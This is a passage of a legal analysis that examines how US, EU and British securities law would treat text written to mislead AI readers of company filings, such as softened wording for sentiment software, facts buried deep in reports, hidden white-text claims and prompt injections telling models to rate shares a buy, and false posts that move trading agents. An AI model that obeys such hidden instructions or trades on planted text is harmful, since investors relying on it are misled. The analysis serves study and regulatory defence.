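| Presumed reliance | Unlikely | Disputed | Unsettled | Yes, in an efficient market |
| Who could win | Almost nobody | SEC, sometimes investors | SEC, prosecutors, perhaps investors | SEC, prosecutors, investors |

### Replacing negative words

The pump maker reports every figure correctly but replaces "loss" with milder words that sentiment software doesn't count as negative. An investor would struggle to identify a false statement. Courts read a prospectus as a whole, as the Second Circuit did in *DeMaria v. Andersen* (2003), and it is hard to argue that a report misleads investors about profit when it shows that profit fell by a third.

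The wording itself would usually count as puffery, which is praise too vague to prove true or false. The consulting firm Keystone gives the example of Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign dental aligners, which called China a "great growth market" and its performance there "tremendous." In 2022 the Ninth Circuit treated these comments, which are stronger claims than neutral wording would be, as ordinary corporate optimism.

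Some euphemisms can hide a fact as well as soften the tone. "Restatement" means that earlier accounts contained an error, so a company that calls one an "update" may hide that error from investors. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can also be misleading if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. A pump maker that says it is "confident in its customer base" could therefore be misleading investors if its managers know that its largest customer has left.

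Sentiment software gives investors a new argument about materiality. If they can show that a milder report raised the share price, they can argue that its wording was not too vague to matter. The company would reply that materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, not on how a crude program reacts. The Supreme Court also held in *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) that a statement's generic nature is relevant evidence that it did not affect the price.

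Emails showing that managers wanted a better sentiment score wouldn't prove scienter, because wanting to make a good impression is not the same as wanting to deceive. But using AI to write the report wouldn't excuse them. Drawing on work co-written by former SEC commissioner Kara Stein, Gensler (2024), then the SEC's chair, said that someone who optimises an algorithm to defraud the public commits fraud. He also asked whether people who deploy a model had recklessly disregarded foreseeable risks. A manager who tells a model to improve the score and signs the result without checking it for false claims could have to answer that question.

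Proving loss would be another obstacle. Investors normally point to a fall in the price when the truth came out, but here the report contained the true figures from the start.

The litigation funder Deminor, which profits from securities lawsuits, had seen none based on misleading tone when it published *AI Drives Misleadingly Positive MD&A in Quarterly Reports*, but it expects that some may follow. The D&O Diary predicts that plaintiffs' lawyers will search the optimistic reports of companies that later get into trouble, and suggests that insurers could screen for such reports first. But plaintiffs would need to show a gap between a report's words and the facts, and a low count of negative words wouldn't be enough.

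### Burying a damaging fact

If the pump maker never mentions the lost customer, its liability depends on what else it has said. In *Macquarie v. Moab*, a company that stored fuel oil was sued by shareholders because it had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel. SEC rules require an MD&A to describe known trends likely to affect results, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone does not violate part (b) of Rule 10b-5. An omission violates it only if it creates a half-truth, a statement that is misleading because of what it leaves out.

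So investors would have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading, such as a claim that customers are loyal. The Court did not decide whether parts (a) and (c) of the rule could cover pure silence.

Investors who bought in a public offering can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It covers registration statements, the documents companies file to sell new securities, which often incorporate the latest 10-K. Investors can sue over the omission of required facts without proving scienter, but their shares must have been issued under the registration statement at issue, as the court confirmed in *DeMaria*.

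A company that does mention the lost customer, but only on page 90, has a better defence, though the buried facts doctrine limits that defence. In *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986), the DC Circuit explained that disclosure is inadequate if it obscures the information it is supposed to reveal. A company can obscure a fact by hiding it in a very long document, or by scattering pieces of it so that a reasonable shareholder can't see how they fit together.

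The doctrine comes from cases about what human shareholders would notice, so disclosing a fact in a paragraph with a plain heading would probably satisfy a court even if some models missed it. The company would be even harder to blame if a model found the fact but gave it little weight, as in Liu and Liu's tests.

Burial claims also conflict with the fraud-on-the-market theory. Merck's pharmacy subsidiary, Medco, counted patients' co-payments as revenue although it never received them. Merck disclosed the practice in April 2002 without giving the total, and the share price hardly moved. It fell two months later, when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter estimated the total using only simple arithmetic. In *In re Merck & Co. Securities Litigation* (2005), the Third Circuit ruled against the investors. It reasoned that if the market for Merck's shares was efficient, as they had argued, the price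 must already have reflected the April disclosure.

Investors who say that the market overlooked page 90 therefore risk undermining their own presumption of reliance. They could reply that *Halliburton* requires only that market professionals generally consider most important public statements, so the market can occasionally miss one. They could also cite other courts of appeals, which require a company claiming that the market knew the truth to show that it reached investors with enough intensity to offset the misleading statements. A fact that investors' software routinely ignored might fail that test, but no court appears to have considered evidence of this kind.

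Scienter would depend on why the company disclosed the lost customer on page 90. Most long reports are badly organised by accident. But if a company tested its draft on several models, found the lost customer mentioned in every output, and moved the paragraph until the mentions stopped, the record of those tests would be strong evidence of intent. Even so, moving the paragraph would not make a clear and complete disclosure false.

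### Hidden text in a filing

If the pump maker falsely writes "no customer accounts for more than 5 percent of sales" in white letters, the company has still put an untrue statement in an official document, and hiding the letters is evidence of scienter. Judge Spader reasoned similarly about the white text in his weight-loss surgery case, though he was applying a court's rules rather than securities law.

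A hidden instruction to rate the shares a buy is harder to classify. It is neither true nor false, so part (b) of Rule 10b-5 fits it badly. Parts (a) and (c) fit better because they cover schemes and deceptive conduct. In *Lorenzo*, an investment banker emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, when its total assets were under $400,000. His boss had supplied the content, so under an earlier ruling Lorenzo had not "made" the statements. The Court still held him liable under parts (a) and (c) for knowingly sending them. The case shows that those parts are broad, but it involved lies, which a hidden instruction may not contain.

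The closest precedent on deceiving a computer is *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009). A Ukrainian trader allegedly hacked into a server, read a company's bad results before their release and bet that its shares would fall. The Second Circuit held that a hacker who misrepresents his identity to get into a computer is being deceptive in the ordinary sense of the word. The court was unsure whether exploiting a weakness in computer code is deception or just theft.

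A hidden instruction could fall on either side of that line. It resembles a false identity if it poses as a message from the software's operator, but looks more like exploiting a weakness if it only makes a model malfunction.

The presumption of reliance is a separate problem because it applies only to misrepresentations that were publicly known. Anyone can download a filing's code from EDGAR, but hidden text is meant to go unnoticed by people. Investors would argue that the text affected the price because the market's software read it. The company would have to argue that its deception was too well hidden for anyone to rely on. A judge might have little sympathy for that argument, but it is a serious one because the Supreme Court refused in *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008) to presume reliance on deceptive acts that were never communicated to the public.

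None of this would prevent the SEC from suing, since it doesn't have to prove reliance.

### Do the filing rules forbid invisible text?

The SEC's filing rules contain no general ban on invisible text. The chapter on preparing documents in the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2024) lets filers set the colour and size of text and include comments that a browser doesn't display. It recommends, but doesn't require, colours that print well in black and white. EDGAR does not scan for "extraneous" information, such as deleted text or editorial comments, and the manual leaves its removal to filers. The SEC's lists of changes for the September 2026 version and the one due on 7 December don't mention hidden text.

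The manual does restrict some related tricks. EDGAR usually suspends a filing that contains characters outside a basic English set. This would stop most attempts to type a Cyrillic "а" directly, though filers can enter some other characters as numeric codes. The manual also limits which tagged facts filers can put in the block that browsers don't display.

Rule 106 of Regulation S-T, the SEC's rules on electronic filing, prohibits executable code, according to the University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Regulation S-T*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 C.F.R. Part 232* defines executable code as instructions to a computer to perform operations beyond a browser's native ability to interpret and display files. Read literally, that describes a prompt injection quite well, but the definition adds that such code may be in binary or script form, which suggests programs rather than English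 sentences. EDGAR's automatic checks wouldn't settle whether the rule covers prompt injections, because they look for forbidden HTML. According to the SEC's *Staff Interpretations and FAQs Related to Interactive Data Disclosure*, they reject in particular anything that could threaten a recipient's security, but a plain sentence in white type contains no forbidden code.

Some companies use invisible text to comply with the rules. Rule 304 (*Graphic, image, audio and video material*) forbids filers from presenting text only as an image if users must be able to search it. The SEC (2015) interpreted the rule to allow required information in a graphic if the filing also includes it as searchable text. In *Searchable Text*, the filing-software company Certent advises customers to put a copy of the words under the image in white one-point type, which it calls the industry's best practice. Companies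 do this with charts in proxy statements and with slides from investor presentations.

Flagging all white text would therefore implicate many honest companies. A fairer test is whether the hidden words match the image above them. If a company added a favorable sentence that isn't on the slide, the general ban on fraud would apply even though the filing rules allow white text.

### A false post by an outsider

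A stranger who falsely posts that police have arrested the pump maker's chief executive makes an untrue statement, and almost any investor would consider an arrest important. If the stranger invented the story, they clearly had scienter. Someone who knowingly passes on another person's lie can be liable under *Lorenzo*, but someone who believes the lie and reposts it lacks scienter unless they were reckless.

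The poster can violate section 10(b) without trading. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), the Second Circuit held that a statement is connected with trading if it is the kind that would reasonably influence investors. Section 9(a)(4) applies only to a poster who is buying, selling, or offering to buy or sell the shares.

Everyone who sold a large stock at the depressed price could use the presumption of reliance, including people who had never heard of the post. The market for a thinly traded stock may not be efficient enough for the presumption to apply. Today's retail agents could move the prices of thinly traded stocks most easily, so the investors most exposed to this kind of attack may find it hardest to sue as a group.

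The owner of a misled agent could instead try to prove reliance directly, but the owner never saw the post, and the agent that acted on it isn't a person. FRT's *Artificial Intelligence Trading Bots* describes a neural network that trades without approval as "essentially, a free agent." FRT, whose business is helping investors recover money, still thinks investors who use such bots can probably use the presumption of reliance, since the bots typically follow the market. Without the presumption, the owner's best argument is that the agent acted on the owner's behalf and with the owner's money, so deceiving the agent deceived the owner. This argument seems sound but is untested.

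### Prosecutions for false market news

Prosecutors and the SEC have brought many cases over false posts and press releases. These four show how the charges change with the method and motive:

| Defendant | False text | Legal action |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Jakob | Fake Emulex press release, 2000 | Pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud, sentenced to 44 months in prison |
| James Craig | Tweets in 2013 from accounts imitating well-known research firms | SEC lawsuit and criminal charges for securities fraud, 2015 |
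| Robert Murray | Fake takeover offer for Fitbit, filed on EDGAR in 2016 | SEC lawsuit and criminal case, in which he pleaded guilty |
| Eric Council Jr. | Role in hacking the SEC's X account, which then announced a false Bitcoin approval, 2024 | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy over identity theft and device fraud, sentenced to 14 months |

A person can be charged without making a profit. Craig's tweets sent one company's shares down 28 percent, but he made only about $97. Murray made around $3,100 on options he had bought shortly before his fake offer appeared on EDGAR. An agent that checked only for an official filing would have found that offer, so a document's presence on EDGAR doesn't prove that it is genuine.

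When the people behind a false report don't trade, prosecutors may use other laws. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged two Syrian hackers over attacks that included the false AP tweet. The charges included perpetrating a hoax about a terrorist attack but did not include securities fraud.

All of these texts could deceive people as well as software, so nobody had to decide whether misleading only the software would have violated securities law.

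### Can a text deceive only software?

No US court appears to have decided whether a company commits securities fraud if its text would mislead investors' software but not a human reader, whether a hidden instruction is a deceptive device, or whether hidden text counts as publicly known. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) found more than a dozen AI-related class actions a year. It sorts them into exaggerated claims about AI, undisclosed AI risks and failures of algorithms, none of which involves misleading a machine reader.

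One argument for liability is that if most professional investors use AI to read companies' documents, a reasonable investor uses AI, and text that corrupts the AI's output corrupts the information that investor receives. The SEC's tagging rules, which *Supporting Retail Investors with AI Enhanced Disclosure* (2024) describes, assume that software reads filings. A company that gave false numbers in its data tags could hardly defend itself by saying that the printed page was correct.

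*Basic* supports this view too. The Court quoted an earlier decision that called the market the "unpaid agent of the investor" because it values shares for the investor. If an investor can rely on a price that other people's programs helped to set, it would be odd for the law to ignore a lie aimed at those programs.

In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit upheld Michael Coscia's convictions for fraud and spoofing. His program placed large futures orders that it was designed to cancel almost immediately, a practice known as spoofing. The orders gave a false impression of demand, and other traders, many of them using programs of their own, reacted to it. The case supports liability for hidden text only by analogy, because it fell under different statutes and a person watching the order book would have seen the same misleading orders.

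The argument against liability also starts with the reasonable investor, who is expected to use tools sensibly. Lee and colleagues found that an AI summary can drop the caveats from even an honest report. If a bad summary could make a true report misleading, companies would be liable for errors in software they had neither chosen nor seen, and a report could become misleading because a vendor updated a model. Rose describes lower courts that already dismiss many claims as "immaterial as a matter of law," and such courts might well say that a reasonable investor would have opened the filing.

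A scienter requirement partly answers this objection because it protects companies that write honestly, but it doesn't address the objection that a true and readable statement deceives nobody who reads it. The Court in *Santa Fe* also warned against stretching section 10(b) to cover every unfair practice. Legal protection for people who trust their software without checking it is circular, because it gives them less reason to check, and unchecked reliance then becomes normal for a reasonable investor.

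The best test is probably whether the company gave the software different information from what it gave people. A company that hides a false claim in white text does this, and treating it as deception requires no new theory of machines. The fund that owns the software received a false statement through a tool it uses to read. If the company instead uses milder words or puts a paragraph on page 90, people and software get the same true text, and the owner is responsible for the software's mistake unless the company has also said something misleading. Refusing to protect investors from false claims in white text would create the kind of roadmap for fraud that the Supreme Court has tried to avoid. A hidden instruction that contains no false claim is the hardest case, though it also gives software something that people can't see.

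Lawsuits may be a poor way to settle these questions, since they come years after the trades and depend on one person's intent. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, argues that AI will push regulators away from punishing individuals for manipulation and towards rules set in advance. For hidden text, such a rule could require every word of prose in a filing to be visible on the page, except text that repeats an image's content. The SEC could then reject or challenge a filing without proving its author's intent.

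## European and British rules, and what regulators have done

Whether a text breaks European law depends mostly on its likely effect on the market, so a careless author can break the law as well as a dishonest one. US securities fraud law depends instead on whether the text deceived investors and whether its author intended that. The main European statute is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR). It protects shares and other securities that trade on European markets, wherever the person manipulating them is.

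### What the Market Abuse Regulation prohibits

Article 15 is one sentence long: "A person shall not engage in or attempt to engage in market manipulation." Article 12 defines manipulation, and three parts of the definition matter for text:

- Article 12(1)(a) covers trades, orders and any other behaviour likely to give false or misleading signals about a security's supply, demand or price, or to fix the price at an artificial level.
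- Article 12(1)(b) covers behaviour that is likely to affect the price and uses a "fictitious device or any other form of deception or contrivance".
- Article 12(1)(c) covers spreading information, including rumours, that is likely to give false or misleading signals, if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false or misleading.

Article 12(1)(c) does not require a human reader. A false claim that makes trading agents sell would seem to give a misleading signal about the price even if no person saw it, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

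A French case shows how demanding the "ought to have known" standard can be. In November 2016 the news agency Bloomberg received a fake press release about accounting errors at Vinci, a construction company, and published headlines within minutes. Vinci's shares fell by about 18 percent. Bloomberg had believed the release, but France's markets regulator, the AMF, fined it €5 million in 2019 because it should have known the information was false. A Paris appeal court later cut the fine to €3 million. Under Rule 10b-5, the same mistake would be a violation only if it was reckless, which US courts describe as an extreme departure from ordinary care.

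### Hidden text and false posts under both laws

Suppose the invented pump maker's shares trade in Frankfurt as well as New York. The table compares how the two laws would probably apply.

| Text | US Rule 10b-5 | EU Market Abuse Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| False claim in white letters in an announcement | Violation if the company meant to deceive or was reckless | Violation if the company ought to have known the claim was false |
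| Hidden instruction to rate the shares a buy | Unsettled | Probably a contrivance, or an attempt if it fails |
| Invented post about the chief executive's arrest | Violation | Violation |
| Careless repost by someone who believes it | No violation unless reckless | Violation if the person ought to have known it was false |

The hidden instruction is easier to fit into the European law because a "contrivance" doesn't have to contain a false statement. Article 12(1)(b) requires a likely effect on the price, and an instruction that most models ignore may not have one. But Article 15 also covers attempts, and the regulation's preamble lists failed technology as one reason an attempt might not be completed. A company whose prompt injection failed could therefore be liable.

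The difference matters most for people who repost other people's lies. A fund manager who reposts the arrest story from an anonymous account without checking it might escape Rule 10b-5 but not Article 12(1)(c). The poster doesn't have to be trading or have a financial motive, though Better Regulation's *Annex II, Section 2 Indicators of manipulative behaviour* lists false information that moves a price in its author's favour as a sign of manipulation. Journalists get some protection, because regulators have to consider press freedom and professional codes unless the journalist profited or meant to mislead the market.

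### The duty to announce bad news

Article 17 requires a company to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably significantly affect the share price, such as news that the pump maker has lost its largest customer. US law has no equally general duty, although companies must report certain events within four business days.

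A European company therefore has less opportunity to wait and disclose the lost customer on page 90 of its next report. The announcement must also allow the public to make a "complete, correct and timely assessment" of the information, and the company may not combine it with marketing. These requirements give a regulator an argument against cheerful wording that Rule 10b-5 doesn't offer. But a milder synonym for "loss" would hardly count as marketing, and Article 17 applies to announcements of inside information, not to every sentence of an annual report.

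A company may delay an announcement if publishing it immediately would harm the company's legitimate interests and the company can keep the information secret. Since June 2026, the delayed news must also not contradict the company's latest public statement on the same matter. If the pump maker has just described its customer base as stable, it can't delay announcing the loss of its largest customer.

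The regulation leaves it to national law whether investors can sue for damages, so regulators do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine for manipulation by a company must be at least €15 million or 15 percent of its annual turnover. A separate directive requires most EU countries to make serious manipulation a crime, but only when it is intentional.

### British law on deceiving a machine

Britain kept *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) in its own law after leaving the EU. The British bans on manipulation are almost the same as the EU's, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforces them. The EU's 2026 changes to Article 17 do not apply in Britain, so the British test for delaying an announcement is still whether the delay is likely to mislead the public.

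The larger differences are in criminal law. The Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly or recklessly make a misleading statement in order to induce another person to trade. A defendant whose text could mislead only software might argue that they had not tried to induce a person to do anything.

The Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, addresses that argument. Under section 2, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond to communications "with or without human intervention". Parliament had in mind cases such as entering a stolen card's number into a payment terminal, but the wording also seems to cover a false claim that only a trading agent will read. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person acted dishonestly and intended to gain money or cause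 a loss. A hidden instruction is a harder case, because the section requires a representation about facts, law or someone's state of mind, and "rate this share a buy" may be none of these.

British investors who sue a company over its published information usually have to show that they relied on it, and they can't count on the American presumption of reliance. In October 2024 the High Court threw out claims against Barclays by funds that had not read the bank's statements and had relied on the market price. In March 2025 another High Court judge let similar claims against Standard Chartered go to trial because the law was still developing. A fund whose software read an announcement falls between an investor who read it and one who relied only on the price, and its case might depend on whether the court treats the software's reading as the fund's own.

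### What regulators have done about AI readers

No securities regulator appears to have written a binding rule about text aimed at machine readers, but some existing rules limit what a misled agent can do. A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. European firms that trade by algorithm have similar duties and must be able to cancel all their orders at once. These controls could stop an agent from spending money it doesn't have, but they wouldn't stop a normal-sized order prompted by a false report of an arrest.

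US brokers must also follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees them. According to *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, these rules, including the duty to supervise the business properly, apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA has found that brokers use generative AI mainly to summarise documents and extract information from them, so brokers also rely on machine readers. It suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and consider whether their safeguards, including data provenance, can identify attackers who use AI.

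These are suggestions, and Ruppert states in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that the post creates no new requirements. The post lists trade execution among the uses of agents that brokers are starting to explore. FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms now use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards include giving agents no access to systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts. Robinhood's agents exist to trade, so they would not meet this safeguard if FINRA meant it to cover agents that act for customers.

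The SEC's public statements have focused on the use of AI to deceive people. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, is looking for schemes that use AI to dupe social media users and for companies that don't properly disclose their own use of AI, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. He told Reuters in October that AI has made scams cheaper to produce at scale. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) also reports his view that brokers need processes to protect retail investors. His interview suggests which cases the SEC might bring, though it creates no duty for brokers.

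The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September and formed a Retail Fraud Working Group, whose subjects include false filings and market manipulation. A hidden claim in a filing or a false post would fall into these categories, so the SEC wouldn't need a new unit to pursue one. New restrictions on agents seem less likely under its current chairman. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) praised the SEC's flexibility towards electronic trading systems in the 1990s as a model for handling new technology.

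In June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent Atkins 13 questions about AI agents in brokerage accounts. They asked whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents will act on manipulated information, prompt injections or social media rumours. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer brings their own agent, and whether the agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser. The deadline for a reply was 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on a personal blog (elmerdata.ai, 2026), reported no public reply as of 13 August, though Atkins may have replied privately.

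Another request in the letter is that the SEC revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025. The proposal dealt with brokers and advisers whose software puts the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. An agent misled by a false story has no such conflict of interest, so reviving the proposal would do little against false news.

European regulators have also relied on existing rules. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in 2024 that management remains responsible for a firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In 2025 it warned individual investors that public AI tools may use outdated or false information. The FCA said the same year that it planned no extra rules for AI. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which can recommend standards but not impose them, has said that firms should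 keep appropriate human oversight and risk controls, according to *US Lawmakers Push SEC for Answers as AI Trading Moves into Retail*.

### Should filings be shorter?

The SEC wants to shorten company filings, and Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that Atkins was considering cuts to disclosures about executive pay and risk factors. In a 2024 study by Deloitte and the University of Southern California, more than 45 percent of the S&P 500 companies examined had lengthened their risk sections over the previous year.

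SEC officials base their arguments mostly on the cost of producing a filing. Joshua White, the agency's chief economist, points out that a company has to verify what it publishes and take responsibility for it. Another official, Sebastian Gomez Abero, argues that if this burden keeps companies from going public, investors' AI tools will have nothing to process.

Critics argue that AI has made reading much less work. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder group As You Sow, accuses the SEC of suppressing information just as investors have become able to handle more of it. Bradford Levy wants the agency to study how managers try to bias what AI extracts from their filings. The SEC could start by running several common models on a sample of filings and checking which important facts their summaries omit.

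Length is still a problem for software, though the critics are right that it is a smaller one than for people. In Liu and Liu's experiments, models found bad news in long documents but gave it less weight. Cutting generic text could therefore help machine readers and reduce companies' costs. Cuts could begin with the risks that could apply to any business, which a rule the SEC adopted in 2020 requires companies to put at the end of the risk section under their own heading. Removing specific facts about pay or risk is different, because software cannot recover information that a company never published.

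### What tagged data can fix

The SEC requires a tagging format for financial statements in which each tag surrounds a number on the page, so people and software normally get the same figure. The EU and Britain require similar tags in listed companies' annual accounts. If the pump maker's page shows a profit of 48.0 in a table headed "millions", the tag identifies the number as net income and gives its period, currency and scale. The tag stays the same if the company replaces "loss" with a milder word elsewhere in the report.

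The scale is a possible weak point, because a company that enters billions instead of millions would show people $48 million and give software $48 billion. But software can detect most such errors by checking whether the tagged figures add up, and an investor can see the discrepancy by comparing the tag with the page.

Tags are less useful for explanations. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, and it can tag that percentage, but the news that the customer has left will probably be in the untagged MD&A. Tagging also does not correct a false figure, and a company can emphasise its own measures, many of them untagged, such as an "adjusted" profit that leaves out unwelcome costs.

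In the model by Cao and colleagues, making filings easier for software to read can either reduce or increase how much a company manages its tone. The tone a company adds is proportional to V / (V + N), where V is uncertainty about its value and N is parsing noise. If V and N are both 1, the fraction is 0.5. Tagged figures that resolve three-quarters of the uncertainty reduce V to 0.25 and the fraction to 0.2, so the company manages its tone 60 percent less. But if the reform also makes the prose perfectly easy to parse, N falls to zero and the fraction rises to 1, double its starting value. Regulators who want less tone management should therefore put more facts into tags, rather than just make the text easier to parse.

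### Proposals for reform

The simplest reform would be to ban filings from containing prose that only machines can read. The main difficulty is that some hidden text is useful, such as searchable copies of words in images and the picture descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people. A dishonest company could put a false claim in text exempted from the ban. The SEC could display all such text on a separate page beside each filing, where investors and journalists could check it.

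Regulators could also screen filings for tone. Keren Bar-Hava, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, urges them to use her AI-MEX score when they review MD&A sections, particularly those of companies under pressure, and argues that this needs no new legislation. US law already requires SEC staff to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, so a score could help them decide which to read first. But most of the companies in her sample had high scores by 2024, so the screen wouldn't narrow the search much. She also suggests that regulators encourage concrete, comparable performance measures in forward-looking statements. This is more promising, because a company can't provide such measures just by changing its wording.

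A third option is to put duties on whoever operates a trading agent. In their questions, Foster and Sherman mention limits on funding, positions and order sizes, as well as approval procedures, transaction logs and a process for customer disputes. The main objection is that nobody has clear control of the agent. The customer chooses it, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the model, and the broker may see only the orders. If the law makes brokers responsible for agents they can't inspect, brokers may block those agents, and customers may give their passwords to agents that log in without permission.

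The content of the duty matters as much as who bears it. A duty to reject false news would be impossible to fulfil in the first minutes after a post if, as Wang and Saxena argue, no one can identify a fake from the text alone. A broker can enforce a limit on order size without knowing whether the news is true. But such a limit would also reduce customers' profits from true stories, so a broker might hesitate to adopt one voluntarily. A legal limit would bind all brokers, so none would lose customers to a rival with looser controls.
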